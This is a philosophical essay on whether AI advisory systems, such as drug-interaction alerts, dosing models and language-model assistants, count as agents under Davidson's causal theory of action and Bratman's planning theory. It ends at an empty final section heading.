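# Whether AI Systems That Give Advice Can Count as Agents

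## What advisory systems are and why their agency is disputed

An advisory system is an AI system that gives information or recommendations and leaves a person to decide and act. Hospitals use such systems to flag dangerous drug combinations and suggest diagnoses, lenders use them to estimate risk, and many people now ask language-model assistants about their health or money. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems are agents, that is, whether they do things in the sense that people do, or only produce output that people then use. On the most widely held account, an action is behavior caused by the agent's own beliefs, desires or intentions. Donald Davidson gave that account its classic form in 1963, and Michael Bratman later added a theory of intentions as parts of plans. The dispute is over whether any of the causes of a system's output, such as an alert on a doctor's screen,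 could be the system's own mental states.

### Warning and braking

Longin's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *The Social Role of AI Advisers* (2023), uses the example of a car to distinguish advisers from systems that act on their own. An AI adviser can only warn the driver that an accident is coming, while what Longin calls an AI partner can take control and brake.

Cars on sale today contain both systems that advise the driver and systems that act. A forward collision warning system tracks the distance to the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver when it gets too short. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US road-safety regulator, says such systems "do not take action to avoid a crash". Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. The two kinds of system can detect the same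 things. Lane departure warning sounds an alert, while lane keeping assistance uses the same sensors to steer or brake the car back into its lane.

"Advisory" therefore describes what a system's output is connected to. It doesn't tell us whether the system has beliefs or goals, since a car that brakes automatically could lack them just as much as one that only warns the driver. The regulator, NHTSA, also doesn't use the distinction to assign responsibility. It tells drivers that they are responsible for driving the vehicle with both collision warning and emergency braking.

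Longin distinguishes two modes of use within the advisory role. In the informing mode, a system supplies an analysis, a probability or a prediction. In the recommending mode, it proposes a course of action, such as a left turn or a treatment that fits a patient's health record. In practice the two modes are hard to separate. A system may only report that two drugs interact, but a doctor who reads this while writing a prescription will take it as a reason to stop.

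### A medication adviser in three versions

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe the antibiotic co-trimoxazole to a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause bleeding. Three quite different systems could advise the doctor.

- Version A is a fixed rule. Pharmacists have entered a list of drug pairs that interact, and when a new order completes one of the pairs, a warning appears on the screen.
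- Version B is a model trained on the records of past patients. It takes this patient's age, weight, kidney function and clotting tests and returns a recommended dose of warfarin.
- Version C is a language-model assistant. It asks whether the patient has bled before, reads the notes, writes out a chain of reasoning and recommends a different antibiotic. With access to the right tools, it could also place the order.

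Verbs such as "asks" and "recommends" are used here to describe the system's output, whether or not the system asks or recommends in the full sense that a pharmacist does.

The versions differ in where their behaviour comes from. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system top-down if it follows rules its developers wrote, and bottom-up if they supply only a learning algorithm and a setting to learn in. Version A is top-down and version B is bottom-up. Version C is harder to place because its language model learned from data, but people wrote much of the program around it. The case for agency looks weakest for version A because every warning it gives can be traced to an entry that somebody typed in.

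Version A is also the most familiar of the three in hospitals, where clinicians mostly dismiss it. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, a study of hospital records, counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, of which staff overrode 98 percent. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives override rates for drug-interaction alerts of between 49 and 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent. It also describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of which were later judged clinically insignificant. These figures leave little doubt that clinicians make the decisions, but they don't measure the system's agency, because people also ignore human advisers.

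Software that can order medicines already exists. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions for residents of Utah. It operates in a "regulatory sandbox", in which state officials can waive laws for AI companies. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every refill order, but the company expected to fully automate refills soon. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the programme to stop, because a renewed medicine can have side effects or interact with other drugs.

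As long as a doctor approves each order, the chatbot's output works as a proposal. Once the review ends, the same output leads directly to a prescription refill, even if the code is unchanged. Much of the disagreement about machine advisers is over whether agency depends on what goes on inside a system or on what the system can bring about in the world. Ending the review cannot create agency on the first view, but perhaps it can on the second.

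### Behaviour, action and the word "intentional"

Behaviour is anything a body or a machine does, whether intended or not. If a doctor's elbow hits the Enter key and an order goes out, that is behaviour, but deliberately pressing the key to send the order is an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity.

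Both words have looser uses. Acid acts on metal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in this very broad sense agency is virtually everywhere. Longin quotes a standard computer science textbook that describes an agent as "just something that acts", and software companies sell "agents" that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hardly anyone would deny that version C can be an agent in those senses. The dispute is about a stricter sense, in which an agent is something that performs intentional actions.

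Philosophers use "intentional" in two ways that are easy to confuse. An *intentional state* is a mental state that is about something, whether or not it involves a purpose. Examples are the doctor's belief that the patient has an infection and the hope that it will clear. An *intention* is one kind of intentional state, a commitment to doing something now or later, such as the doctor's plan to check the patient's clotting on Friday. An *intentional action* is something done on purpose, usually for a reason, such as sending the order.

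Having a belief, intending something and acting on purpose are different things. The doctor can believe that the patient has an infection without intending anything, and can intend to check the clotting on Friday and then forget. A machine could also do some of these without the others. Even if some internal state of version B really is about this patient's risk of bleeding, we would still have to ask whether that state is a belief, whether version B intends anything, and whether it does anything on purpose.

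One event can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you do not know is there. You did not alert the burglar intentionally, but on the view Davidson shared with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, it is still something you did, because the event was intentional under at least one description, "turning on the light". In the same way, the doctor who intentionally sends the order also sets off version A's warning, though not intentionally.

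Causing a haemorrhage can therefore count as something version B did even if version B did not mean to cause one. But version B must have behaved intentionally under some description, perhaps "recommending five milligrams". If there is no such description, nothing that follows from the recommendation counts as version B's action.

Whether advisory systems are agents matters partly because of responsibility, since Longin holds that only agents can be responsible for what they do. *Owning Decisions*, an article on AI decision support, separates accountability from attributability. Accountability requires that an agent knew what she was doing and had control over it, while attributability rests on the idea that actions express something of the agent. A doctor who follows a dose recommendation she cannot check may meet these conditions only in part, and it is an open question whether the system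 could meet them at all. Everyday judgement is an uncertain guide. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people gave an AI warning system in a car a share of the responsibility while also calling it a tool.

### The argument for a further category

Longin's paper of 2020 and dissertation of 2023 make largely the same case. In steps, it runs as follows.

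1. Something acts, in the strict sense, only if its own intentional states cause its behaviour in the right way.
2. AI systems have no intentional states of their own.
3. So AI systems, advisers included, are not agents in the strict sense (from 1 and 2).
4. AI advisers are nevertheless more than tools.
5. The weaker concept of minimal agency, which requires no mental states, cannot mark the differences between AI systems, because all of them satisfy it.
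6. So AI advisers need a further category, somewhere between tools and human agents (from 3, 4 and 5).

Premise 1 has a long philosophical tradition. Testing it means asking which mental states Davidson and Bratman require for agency, and whether accounts that define agency without mental states have shown that requirement to be too strict. Longin gives some reasons to doubt the premise. Most of what people do in a day is automatic, and we are inclined to say that young children act even when they lack the mental states the theory requires.

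The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is its least secure part. In 2020 Longin defended the premise by distinguishing states that get their meaning from the system itself from states whose meaning developers or observers supply. Longin argued that only the first kind would meet Davidson's requirements, and that such states would have to emerge from the system because they are located in neither its hardware nor its software. No current system, Longin held, was capable of that. The point about hardware and software comes from the philosopher Thomas Powers, but by 2023 Longin was using Powers to support nearly the opposite view. Longin now argued that objecting that intentional states are found in neither hardware nor software confuses mental states with physical ones, and that it would be unjustified to rule out that complex AI systems have mental states humans cannot comprehend.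 The dissertation still concludes that AI systems lack intentional states, but after that concession the conclusion needs more support than the dissertation gives it.

The 2020 paper drew its examples from expert systems, case-based reasoners and models of human cognition. These have much more in common with versions A and B than with version C, an assistant that can discuss a patient's history. An argument that no system of that period had beliefs would therefore need further support to apply to version C.

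Whether premise 2 is true depends on several distinct questions that are easily confused. Can a machine's states be about something without people giving them that meaning? Do current systems have beliefs, and do they have desires or goals of their own? If they do, do those states cause the advice in the right way? The answers depend partly on what one thinks a belief is. Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains or predicts its behaviour well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in machines on a view of this sort. Realists also require internal states of the right kind, and it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have them.

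Even if premise 2 were false and version C had beliefs and goals that caused its output, it would be an agent in its role as adviser only if giving advice is itself an action. Giving advice seems clearly to be an action when a colleague says "I would lower the dose", but this is much less clear when a dashboard beeps to alert its user.

Premise 4 depends on what a tool is. For Longin, a basic tool has no independent processing and no goal-directed behaviour. Versions B and C are fairly clearly more than that. Version A looks up a pair of drugs in a list, following a procedure its developers fully specified, and it is hard to see what makes it more than a tool. Yet version A has minimal agency on the 2020 paper's reading, because somebody programmed it to fulfil a function. Whether that is enough is a question for accounts of agency that don't require mental states, and some of their own proponents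 think that no artificial system counts as an agent.

Premise 5 and the step to a new category remain. Longin objects that the strict concept of agency includes no AI systems and the minimal concept includes all of them, so neither can be used to distinguish diagnostic software from a humanoid robot. This is a fair observation, but someone could accept it and still deny that a new category is needed. Version A follows a written rule, version B learned from records, and version C can hold a conversation and might place an order. These descriptions already distinguish the three versions, and a new category of agency would have to explain something that they leave out.

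## Davidson's theory: an action is an event caused by the agent's reasons

Three of Davidson's papers from the 1960s and 1970s gave the standard form to the idea that something acts, in the strict sense, only if its own mental states cause its behaviour. Davidson (2001) reprinted them in *Essays on Actions and Events*, with an introduction pointing out where his later papers contradict his earlier ones. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is about what it means to explain an action by giving the agent's reason. "Agency" (1971) is about the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to her. "Freedom to Act" (1973) contains the cases that have been a problem for the theory ever since.

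### A want and a belief

Suppose the doctor in the medication example cancels the order for co-trimoxazole and a colleague asks why. The doctor could answer "I don't want her to bleed" or "it interacts with warfarin". Davidson held that such answers point to a pair of mental states, which he called the primary reason. One is a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, here those that avoid bleeding, and the other is a belief that cancelling this order is such an action. We rarely mention both because the listener can infer the other.

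Davidson deliberately defines "pro attitude" broadly, to include urges, passing fancies, moral views, social conventions and lifelong goals, so long as they incline the agent towards actions of some kind. Having a pro attitude towards an action doesn't imply approving of it. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and not think it worth doing even as he gives in. To meet this part of the theory, a machine would therefore need some state of its own that favours one kind of output over another, but it would not need considered values.

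In the 1963 paper the theory comes down to two conditions, which we can call fit and cause.

- Fit: a reason is the agent's primary reason for an action, under a given description, only if it combines a pro attitude towards actions that have some property with the belief that this action, so described, has that property.
- Cause: the primary reason for an action is its cause.

In *Intention*, a survey of how Davidson's view developed, Ferrero points out that only the belief refers to the particular action. The doctor could satisfy her wish to avoid a bleed equally well by cancelling the order now or in five minutes, with the mouse or by telephone. Her belief connects that general wish to what she actually does.

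Together the two states show what the agent saw in the action. Davidson compared them to the premises of a short argument: actions that avoid bleeding have something in their favour, cancelling this order avoids bleeding, so cancelling it has something in its favour. This justifies the action only in a thin sense, since the doctor may have overlooked a better drug or weighed the risks badly. She also doesn't have to go through the argument. In a later paper, Davidson required only that she could have reasoned this way, given time and awareness of her own attitudes. So version B's lack of visible deliberation doesn't count against its being an agent, and the theory does not require version C's written reasoning.

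### Why a reason that fits may not be the reason

When the 1963 paper appeared, many philosophers under Wittgenstein's influence held that reasons explain an action by making it intelligible, not by causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Both pairs of attitudes make his trip intelligible, but he went because he wanted the haircut, and the view leaves that difference unexplained. Davidson thought the only available explanation was that the first pair caused him to go and the second did not. Philosophers now call the demand for some other explanation "Davidson's Challenge".

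A. I. Melden objected that reasons cannot cause actions, because a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn without wanting or intending to signal. But the sun causes sunburn, even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Another objection was that beliefs and desires are standing states, while causes are events. Davidson replied that we say a plate broke because it had a crack, and that there is usually a suitable event as well, such as a driver noticing that the turn is coming up.

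The objection about laws matters more for machines. Causes are supposed to fall under general laws, and there is no strict law that people who want something and see how to get it will act. Davidson agreed but denied that this mattered. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages, though some law in the vocabulary of physics covers the case. Likewise, we could show that a want and a belief caused version C's recommendation without finding a law about machine beliefs. It would be enough to show that they are physical states of the computer and that they caused the output.

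Agents may not know which of their reasons caused an action. If you poison Charles, you may tell yourself that you did it to spare him pain when you actually did it to get him out of the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1977 review, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, of many experiments in which people explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out their own reasons partly by interpretation, not that reasons never cause actions.

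### One event under several descriptions

The fit condition mentions a description because a reason explains an action only under certain descriptions. In the burglar example, wanting light explains why you turned on the light but not why you alerted the burglar. The requirement that an action be intentional under at least one description comes from "Agency", where Davidson tested it on a range of cases.

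Davidson describes three cases of spilling coffee. I may spill my coffee on purpose. I may empty my cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is my action but not an intentional one. Or you may jog my arm, in which case the spilling is not my action, although it is still correct to say that I spilled the coffee. The grammar of a sentence therefore doesn't show whether its subject acted. "Version B recommended five milligrams" has the same form whether or not version B is an agent.

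Davidson counted miscalculating a sum as an action, even though nobody can do it intentionally, because whoever miscalculates is calculating and intends to get the right answer. We readily say that a model "made a mistake" when it returns a dangerous dose. On Davidson's account, it made a mistake in the sense that a pharmacist does only if it was trying to do something else. Otherwise the dose is a faulty output, like a high reading from a broken thermometer.

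We can describe an action by its consequences. Someone who moves a finger may also have flipped a switch, lit the room and alerted a burglar. Davidson, borrowing Joel Feinberg's term, called this the "accordion effect" and observed that it applies only to agents. An officer who presses a button to call for tea, and so fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, but he hasn't if a wave throws him against the button. Saying that a ball broke a window is shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. "The alert prevented a haemorrhage" may be true in the same way.

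Alvin Goldman held that the person at the switch performs four actions, where Davidson counted only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that little else depends on the count, and whether AI advisers can be agents doesn't seem to depend on it either.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson himself published the best-known counterexamples to a simple causal theory. In one, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His want and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hold to loosen, but he did not let go on purpose. In another case, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman did act,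 since he fired on purpose, but we hesitate to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

The pig case is generally considered easier to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the usual answer is to require that the result come about as the agent planned, and the gunman's plan didn't involve pigs. That requirement doesn't help with the climber, because opening one's hand is a basic action, which one can do without doing anything else first. There may be no further plan for the event to depart from.

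Alfred Mele and Myles Brand proposed that the mental state must be the proximate cause of the movement. This excludes the climber, whose nervousness comes between his thought and his loosening grip. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and the hand movement it causes, so the proposal needs a way to distinguish harmless intermediate steps from harmful ones.

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop look instead at whether the behaviour is sensitive to circumstances. Someone who lets go on purpose will open his fingers further if the rope turns out to be sticky, and may do something else if he realises that a safety latch still ties the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would move the same way in both cases. Harry Frankfurt criticised the causal theory for looking at what comes before a movement. He thought a movement is an action because the agent guides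 it while it is happening. Kieran Setiya combines the two views, requiring that the desire cause the behaviour and then keep guiding it towards the desire's object.

We can test for sensitivity and guidance, in people or machines, by changing the circumstances and watching whether the behaviour changes to suit. But they aren't enough for a theory of action, because a thermostat also adjusts to changed conditions. The test is informative only if the states that do the adjusting are a want and a belief. Markus Schlosser's proposal that a mental state must cause the movement in virtue of its content addresses this more directly. In a machine, what the state is about, and not some incidental feature of it, would have to explain the output.

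Davidson doubted that any such repair would yield a full definition. He considered requiring that the climber's want and belief first cause him to want to loosen his hold. But the original want and belief could cause this new want in the wrong way, or the new want could cause the loosening in the wrong way. In a 1963 footnote, he had warned that it is not sufficient for reasons to fit an action and cause it. He still expected to find the missing condition then, but by 1973 he despaired of spelling it out.

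How much the problem of deviant causal chains matters depends on what the theory is for. Ferrero thinks it does no damage to Davidson's own position, because Davidson held that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones, so nobody should expect a purely causal definition of "the right way". Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, also defends Davidson's pessimism about finding such a definition and sees a valuable insight in it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and should instead define agency by control. Since no finished formula for non-deviant causation exists, anyone assessing an AI adviser has to compare its case with clear human cases and argue about how alike they are.

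### Intention, and the main rivals

In 1963 Davidson held that the phrase "with the intention of" does not refer to a mental state. On this view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only describes his going in terms of his reasons. By the 1978 paper "Intending", Davidson had changed his mind. He argued that someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it, so the intention must itself be a mental state.

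Davidson identified intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. A desire supports an action only in some respect. For example, eating a sweet is desirable in so far as it is sweet, but that may not count for much if the sweet is poisonous. To intend to eat it is to judge that eating it is desirable overall, given everything else one believes. An intention is also not a prediction. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that he is succeeding, but if all ten come out, he has still made them intentionally.

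Rival theorists deny that causation by mental states makes an event an action. Agent-causal theorists such as Roderick Chisholm hold that the agent causes the action, and that this causation does not reduce to causation by events in her mind. Davidson objected that if the agent's causing is a separate event, we must ask whether it is itself an action, and if it isn't separate, we have merely repeated that she acted. Teleological theorists explain actions by their goals. On their view, Mary ate asparagus for her health and not for the taste if she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy. Causal theorists will ask what makes that true. Elizabeth Anscombe made the agent's practical knowledge central. A man who pumps water intentionally knows, without having to observe himself, that he is pumping and why. Paul notes in *Deviant Formal Causation* that some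 of these rivals also speak of causes. Causal theorists differ in claiming that an event's mental antecedents make it an intentional action.

### The three advisers against the theory

For an alert, a dose or a recommendation to be a system's intentional action on Davidson's theory, four things have to be true.

1. The system has a pro attitude, a state of its own that favours outputs of some kind.
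2. It believes that this output, under some description, is of that kind.
3. That attitude and that belief caused the output, and did not merely fit it.
4. They caused it in the right way.

Davidson's 1978 revision adds an intention to the account. Most medical advice involves competing considerations, such as the risks of a bleed and of an untreated infection. A system might have attitudes that bear on both and still lack an intention, a state that settles the matter in favour of one drug.

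Version A is the fixed list of drug pairs. The want and belief behind its warning most naturally belong to the pharmacists, who wanted to prevent bleeding and believed that the two drugs interact. Typing in the pair was their action and, through the accordion effect, so was alerting the doctor. Version A's role is like that of the poison in Davidson's example of a queen who pours poison into a king's ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing more to do, and the poison kills him.

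To count version A itself as an agent, we would need to know that it contains a belief and also a separate state that favours warnings, or safety. An entry in the list is at best a candidate for the belief. The only evidence for a want is that the system warns whenever a listed pair turns up. The 1963 paper contrasts desires with solubility in water. One test settles whether something is soluble, but a desire also shows itself in feelings and in behaviour other than the action we are trying to explain. A "desire to warn" in version A would be like solubility. An interpretivist could still attribute it, but it wouldn't help them predict anything they couldn't predict from the written rule. Since anyone can read the code, few facts about version A remain to be discovered, and those we have count against its being an agent.

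Version B, the dosing model, requires more investigation because no one chose this patient's dose in advance. An investigator would have to establish whether some internal state represents, say, the patient's risk of bleeding, and whether that state is a belief or just an intermediate value in calculating the dose.

A pro attitude is harder to find. Training adjusted the model until its doses matched those that had worked for earlier patients, but that was the target of the training procedure, and the finished model need not contain anything that favours safe doses. Wants can change while beliefs stay the same. A doctor who stopped caring about bleeding, for example, would prescribe differently even with the same beliefs about the patient. We would have to know whether some change inside version B could likewise alter its doses without altering its estimates. If not, version B resembles someone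 who works out which dose fits the records and has no preference about what happens to the patient.

Version C, the language-model assistant, can easily satisfy the fit condition in what it writes. It may state that co-trimoxazole raises the risk of bleeding and that another antibiotic avoids this, which is a primary reason written out almost in full. But suppose the notes mention that the patient's previous doctor preferred the other antibiotic, and that remark alone produced the recommendation. The stated reason would then fit the recommendation without having caused it. Testing for this would require varying the candidate causes separately and seeing when the recommendation changes. A false explanation would not by itself disqualify version C, since people give false explanations too, but it would make the text poor evidence for the third requirement.

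How the reasons cause the action also matters. If the word "bleeding" in version C's draft tripped a safety filter, the filter might discard the draft and insert a stock recommendation that happens to name the same antibiotic. Any wants and beliefs behind the draft would then fit the final output and would have helped to cause it, much as the climber's did. To rule this out, we would need to know how the whole program is built, not only the language model.

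This all assumes that version C has wants and beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson tied such attitudes to linguistic competence, which is a reason to doubt that versions A and B have them. Whether version C has them is debatable.

### What a machine's basic act could be

An action has to be an event, and Davidson argued that for people it is always a movement of the body. The doctor who cancels the order moves a finger. Cancelling the order and protecting the patient are that same movement, described by its effects. Davidson wrote, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In 1979 he added a note that this sentence is misleading out of context. He argued that I do no more than move my body even when I move the earth, although it sounds as if I do.

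The remark would exclude a program on a hospital server if read literally, but Davidson used "movement" broadly enough to include standing still, deciding and computing, although he set these cases aside as difficult. His treatment of speech is the closest model for an adviser. Few speakers know which muscles they use, but they do know what they are doing under one description, namely moving the mouth in just the way needed to produce the words they have in mind. By analogy, version C's basic act would be to carry out whatever operations put this recommendation on the screen, and version B's would be to compute the dose.

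The analogy holds only if some state of version C amounts to knowing that it is recommending an antibiotic, because Davidson thought that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description. Including "computing" among human acts doesn't make every computation an act, since saying that a pocket calculator computes leaves open whether it does anything on purpose. An event is a basic act only if it is intentional under some description, and whether version C's output is intentional depends on the wants and beliefs that caused it, not on whether version C has a body.

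This also applies to the chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah. If its output is an action at all, the action ends once the output leaves the system. If doctors stopped reviewing the output, we could redescribe it as "renewing a prescription", but that could not turn a mere event into an action. While the review lasts, a doctor's intentional action comes between the output and the refill, and Davidson was undecided about how far the accordion effect extends in such cases. He wrote that if Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we may or may not say that Jones killed Clifford.

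### All agency or one central kind

Davidson's comparisons in "Agency" are narrow, although his test there, that an event has an agent only if it is intentional under some description, reads like a claim about all agency. Ferrero observes that Davidson contrasted intentional actions with mere happenings and with the unintended sides of intentional actions, and did not discuss the simpler, goal-directed behaviour that many philosophers attribute to animals. Ferrero adds that a simple pairing of a want and a belief might even suit such behaviour better than it suits human deliberation, which involves weighing reasons and planning ahead.

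There is a good case for the narrower reading, which takes the causal theory as an account of one central kind of agency, intentional agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency recommends this reading, which allows for more basic kinds that need no mental representations. As the encyclopedia puts it, a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire does not, and it would be odd to withhold judgement on this until someone has shown that cats have beliefs.

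How much we can conclude from the four requirements depends on this choice. Since Davidson never found a sufficient set of conditions, an adviser that met all four would have a strong but not conclusive claim to be an agent. An adviser that failed them would not be an agent at all on the wide reading. On the narrow reading, it would lack only the kind of agency the doctor exercises when she cancels the order, and might still have a simpler kind.

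## Bratman's theory: intentions as parts of plans

Most of Davidson's examples are brief actions, such as flipping a switch or letting go of a rope. Treatment of a patient on warfarin lasts for weeks, and what the doctor does on any one day depends heavily on what she decided earlier. Michael Bratman's planning theory starts from cases like this. Bratman holds that an intention is a distinct kind of mental state that works as part of a larger plan and does not reduce to beliefs and desires. If he is right, a system could have beliefs and desires but lack the intentions that human agents have.

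### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why we don't leave every decision to the last moment. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so we can do little of it when the time comes to act, and deciding ahead lets us use thinking we did earlier. We also need to coordinate with other people and with our own later activities. Once the doctor intends to check the patient's clotting on Friday, she can book the laboratory and ask the patient to come in. Wanting to check it and believing that Friday would suit would not be enough, because she could do both and still be undecided.

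Sometimes desires and beliefs cannot settle a choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone finds Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive for a holiday but can visit only one. Forming an intention to go to Daytona Beach ends the deliberation and makes it worth booking a hotel there. This is a problem for Davidson's later view that intending something means judging it desirable overall, because the holidaymaker judges both places equally desirable but intends to visit only one.

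### What an intention does

Bratman explains what an intention is by describing its roles and the norms that apply to it. In his example, a traveller intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention prompts reasoning about means, because the traveller now needs a way to get to the airport. Intentions also filter out options. The traveller has planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out an afternoon limousine and leaves a taxi or a bus afterwards. The traveller weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between these remaining options.

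Suppose the traveller decides to take a taxi at six. When six o'clock comes, that intention normally controls what he does, and he at least tries to take one. A desire doesn't control action in this way, since people want many things that they never try to get. People also tend not to reconsider their intentions. Unless something relevant changes, the traveller doesn't keep asking himself whether to fly home on Sunday.

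Three norms go with these roles:

- Consistency: it should be possible to carry out all of one's plans together in a world where one's beliefs are true.
- Means-end coherence: one should fill in a plan with means and preliminary steps by the time one believes they are needed.
- Stability: one should not reopen settled questions too readily, although no intention is irrevocable.

Intentions are subject to a norm of consistency that does not apply to desires. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational. Intending to do both would be irrational. The norm requires only that an intention be consistent with one's beliefs, not that one be confident of carrying it out. Someone who tends to ride home on "automatic pilot" can intend to stop at the bookshop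 on the way while doubting that he will remember.

Stability is the most disputed of the three. Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report", which one has no general reason to act on if the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the effort of reconsidering. Suppose you have chosen the theatre over a piano concert and find at the door that the tickets cost more than you expected. If you reconsidered, you might find the concert slightly better. But you would have to work out how to get there and whether it fits the rest of your evening, and the gain might not be worth the effort. So it can be reasonable to go to the theatre, even though you would have chosen the concert if you had started afresh.

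People usually rely on habits to settle whether to reconsider a plan, and rarely deliberate about it. Bratman calls such a habit reasonable if its expected long-term effect on satisfying the person's rational desires is good enough. He limits this defence because a reflective person who follows a useful habit even when she can see that it does harm would be engaging in something like "rule-worship". He conjectures that these limits may not be needed for AI, where the task is to design a system that works well overall.

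### Intending to do something and doing it intentionally

Bratman uses a three-stage video game example to argue against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that whoever does something intentionally must have intended to do that very thing.

A skilled player steers a missile towards a target in a difficult game. He doubts that he will hit it, but he tries, and he succeeds because of his skill. He hits the target intentionally, and so far we can also say that he intended to hit it.

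The player then plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally. He tries equally hard at both games, so if he intends to hit target 1, he also intends to hit target 2.

In the last stage the player knows that the two games are linked so that he can't hit both targets: if both missiles are about to strike, the machines shut down. There is a reward for hitting either target, so he sensibly tries for each. He hits target 1, and does so as intentionally as before. According to the Simple View, he must have intended to hit it, and by symmetry he must have intended to hit target 2 as well. But he knows he can't hit both, so having both intentions would be irrational, and what he did was not irrational. He therefore hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

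A defender of the Simple View could reply that the only thing the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. That would be plausible if he had fired a single shot at two targets close together. In Bratman's case, though, the player's sight of target 1 guided the hand aiming at it, and he stopped because he saw that he had hit it. The defender could also argue that the reward gives the player a good reason to have both intentions, even if they are inconsistent. Bratman answers that the player only has to try to hit each target, and he can intend to try without intending to hit each one.

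Bratman concludes that someone who does something intentionally intends something, but not necessarily that thing. Suppose a runner intends to run a marathon and knows, before and during the race, that running it will wear down her shoes, which are a family heirloom. We may well say that she wears them down intentionally. But she doesn't intend to, because she isn't looking for ways to wear them down.

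This gives us a way to test for intentions in a machine. If a system predicts that its recommendation will cause a side effect and makes the recommendation anyway, that alone doesn't show that it intended the side effect. We would have to find out whether it also searched for ways to bring about the side effect, or rejected options that would have prevented it. A system also doesn't need a plan to act. Bratman left open whether someone who reaches up to catch an unexpected ball has any intention, so his theory allows that a system that answers a query immediately, without a plan, could still be acting intentionally.

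### Self-governing policies

Intentions can be general policies, such as exercising once a week. Policies can also be about deliberation, like a patient's policy of giving little weight to cost when her health is at stake. In a 2000 essay, Bratman called such policies self-governing. According to Muckle's *Self-Governing Policies* (2023), Bratman used them, together with a view of personal identity derived from Locke, to explain agency in terms of attitudes alone.

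Bratman wanted to explain cases where people act on a desire without identifying with it. We want to say that the desire, rather than the person, controlled the action, but it is hard to say what the person is apart from her attitudes. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) rejects the idea of a separate self who directs the action. He argues that a person governs her own action when her practical standpoint guides it, and that this standpoint includes her plans and her policies about what should count in deliberation. The standpoint also has to be coherent enough for there to be a fact about where she stands.

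Planning alone doesn't guarantee self-governance. Ulysses made a good plan when he arranged to be tied to the mast, but while the sirens sang, the ropes determined what he did, rather than his own standpoint. Bratman counts this as successful self-management without self-governance.

Governing oneself over time also requires a connection between one's choices. Bratman takes up Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French. He decides to stay, then later decides to fight, though he has learned nothing new. Each decision rests on a value he holds, and he thinks the two values cannot be compared, so he may govern himself at both times. But he governs himself less over time than he would have if he had kept to his first decision. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law for good reasons governs herself over time more than he does,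 because her plan to earn the degree still connects what she does before and after the switch.

Self-governance in Bratman's sense is a richer kind of agency than planning. A program could store a plan and carry it out while always using weights for risks that a hospital committee had entered. To be self-governing, it would also need its own policies about those weights. But agency in the strict sense doesn't require such policies, since Sartre's young man acts intentionally each time he acts on one of his decisions.

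### From the theory to programs

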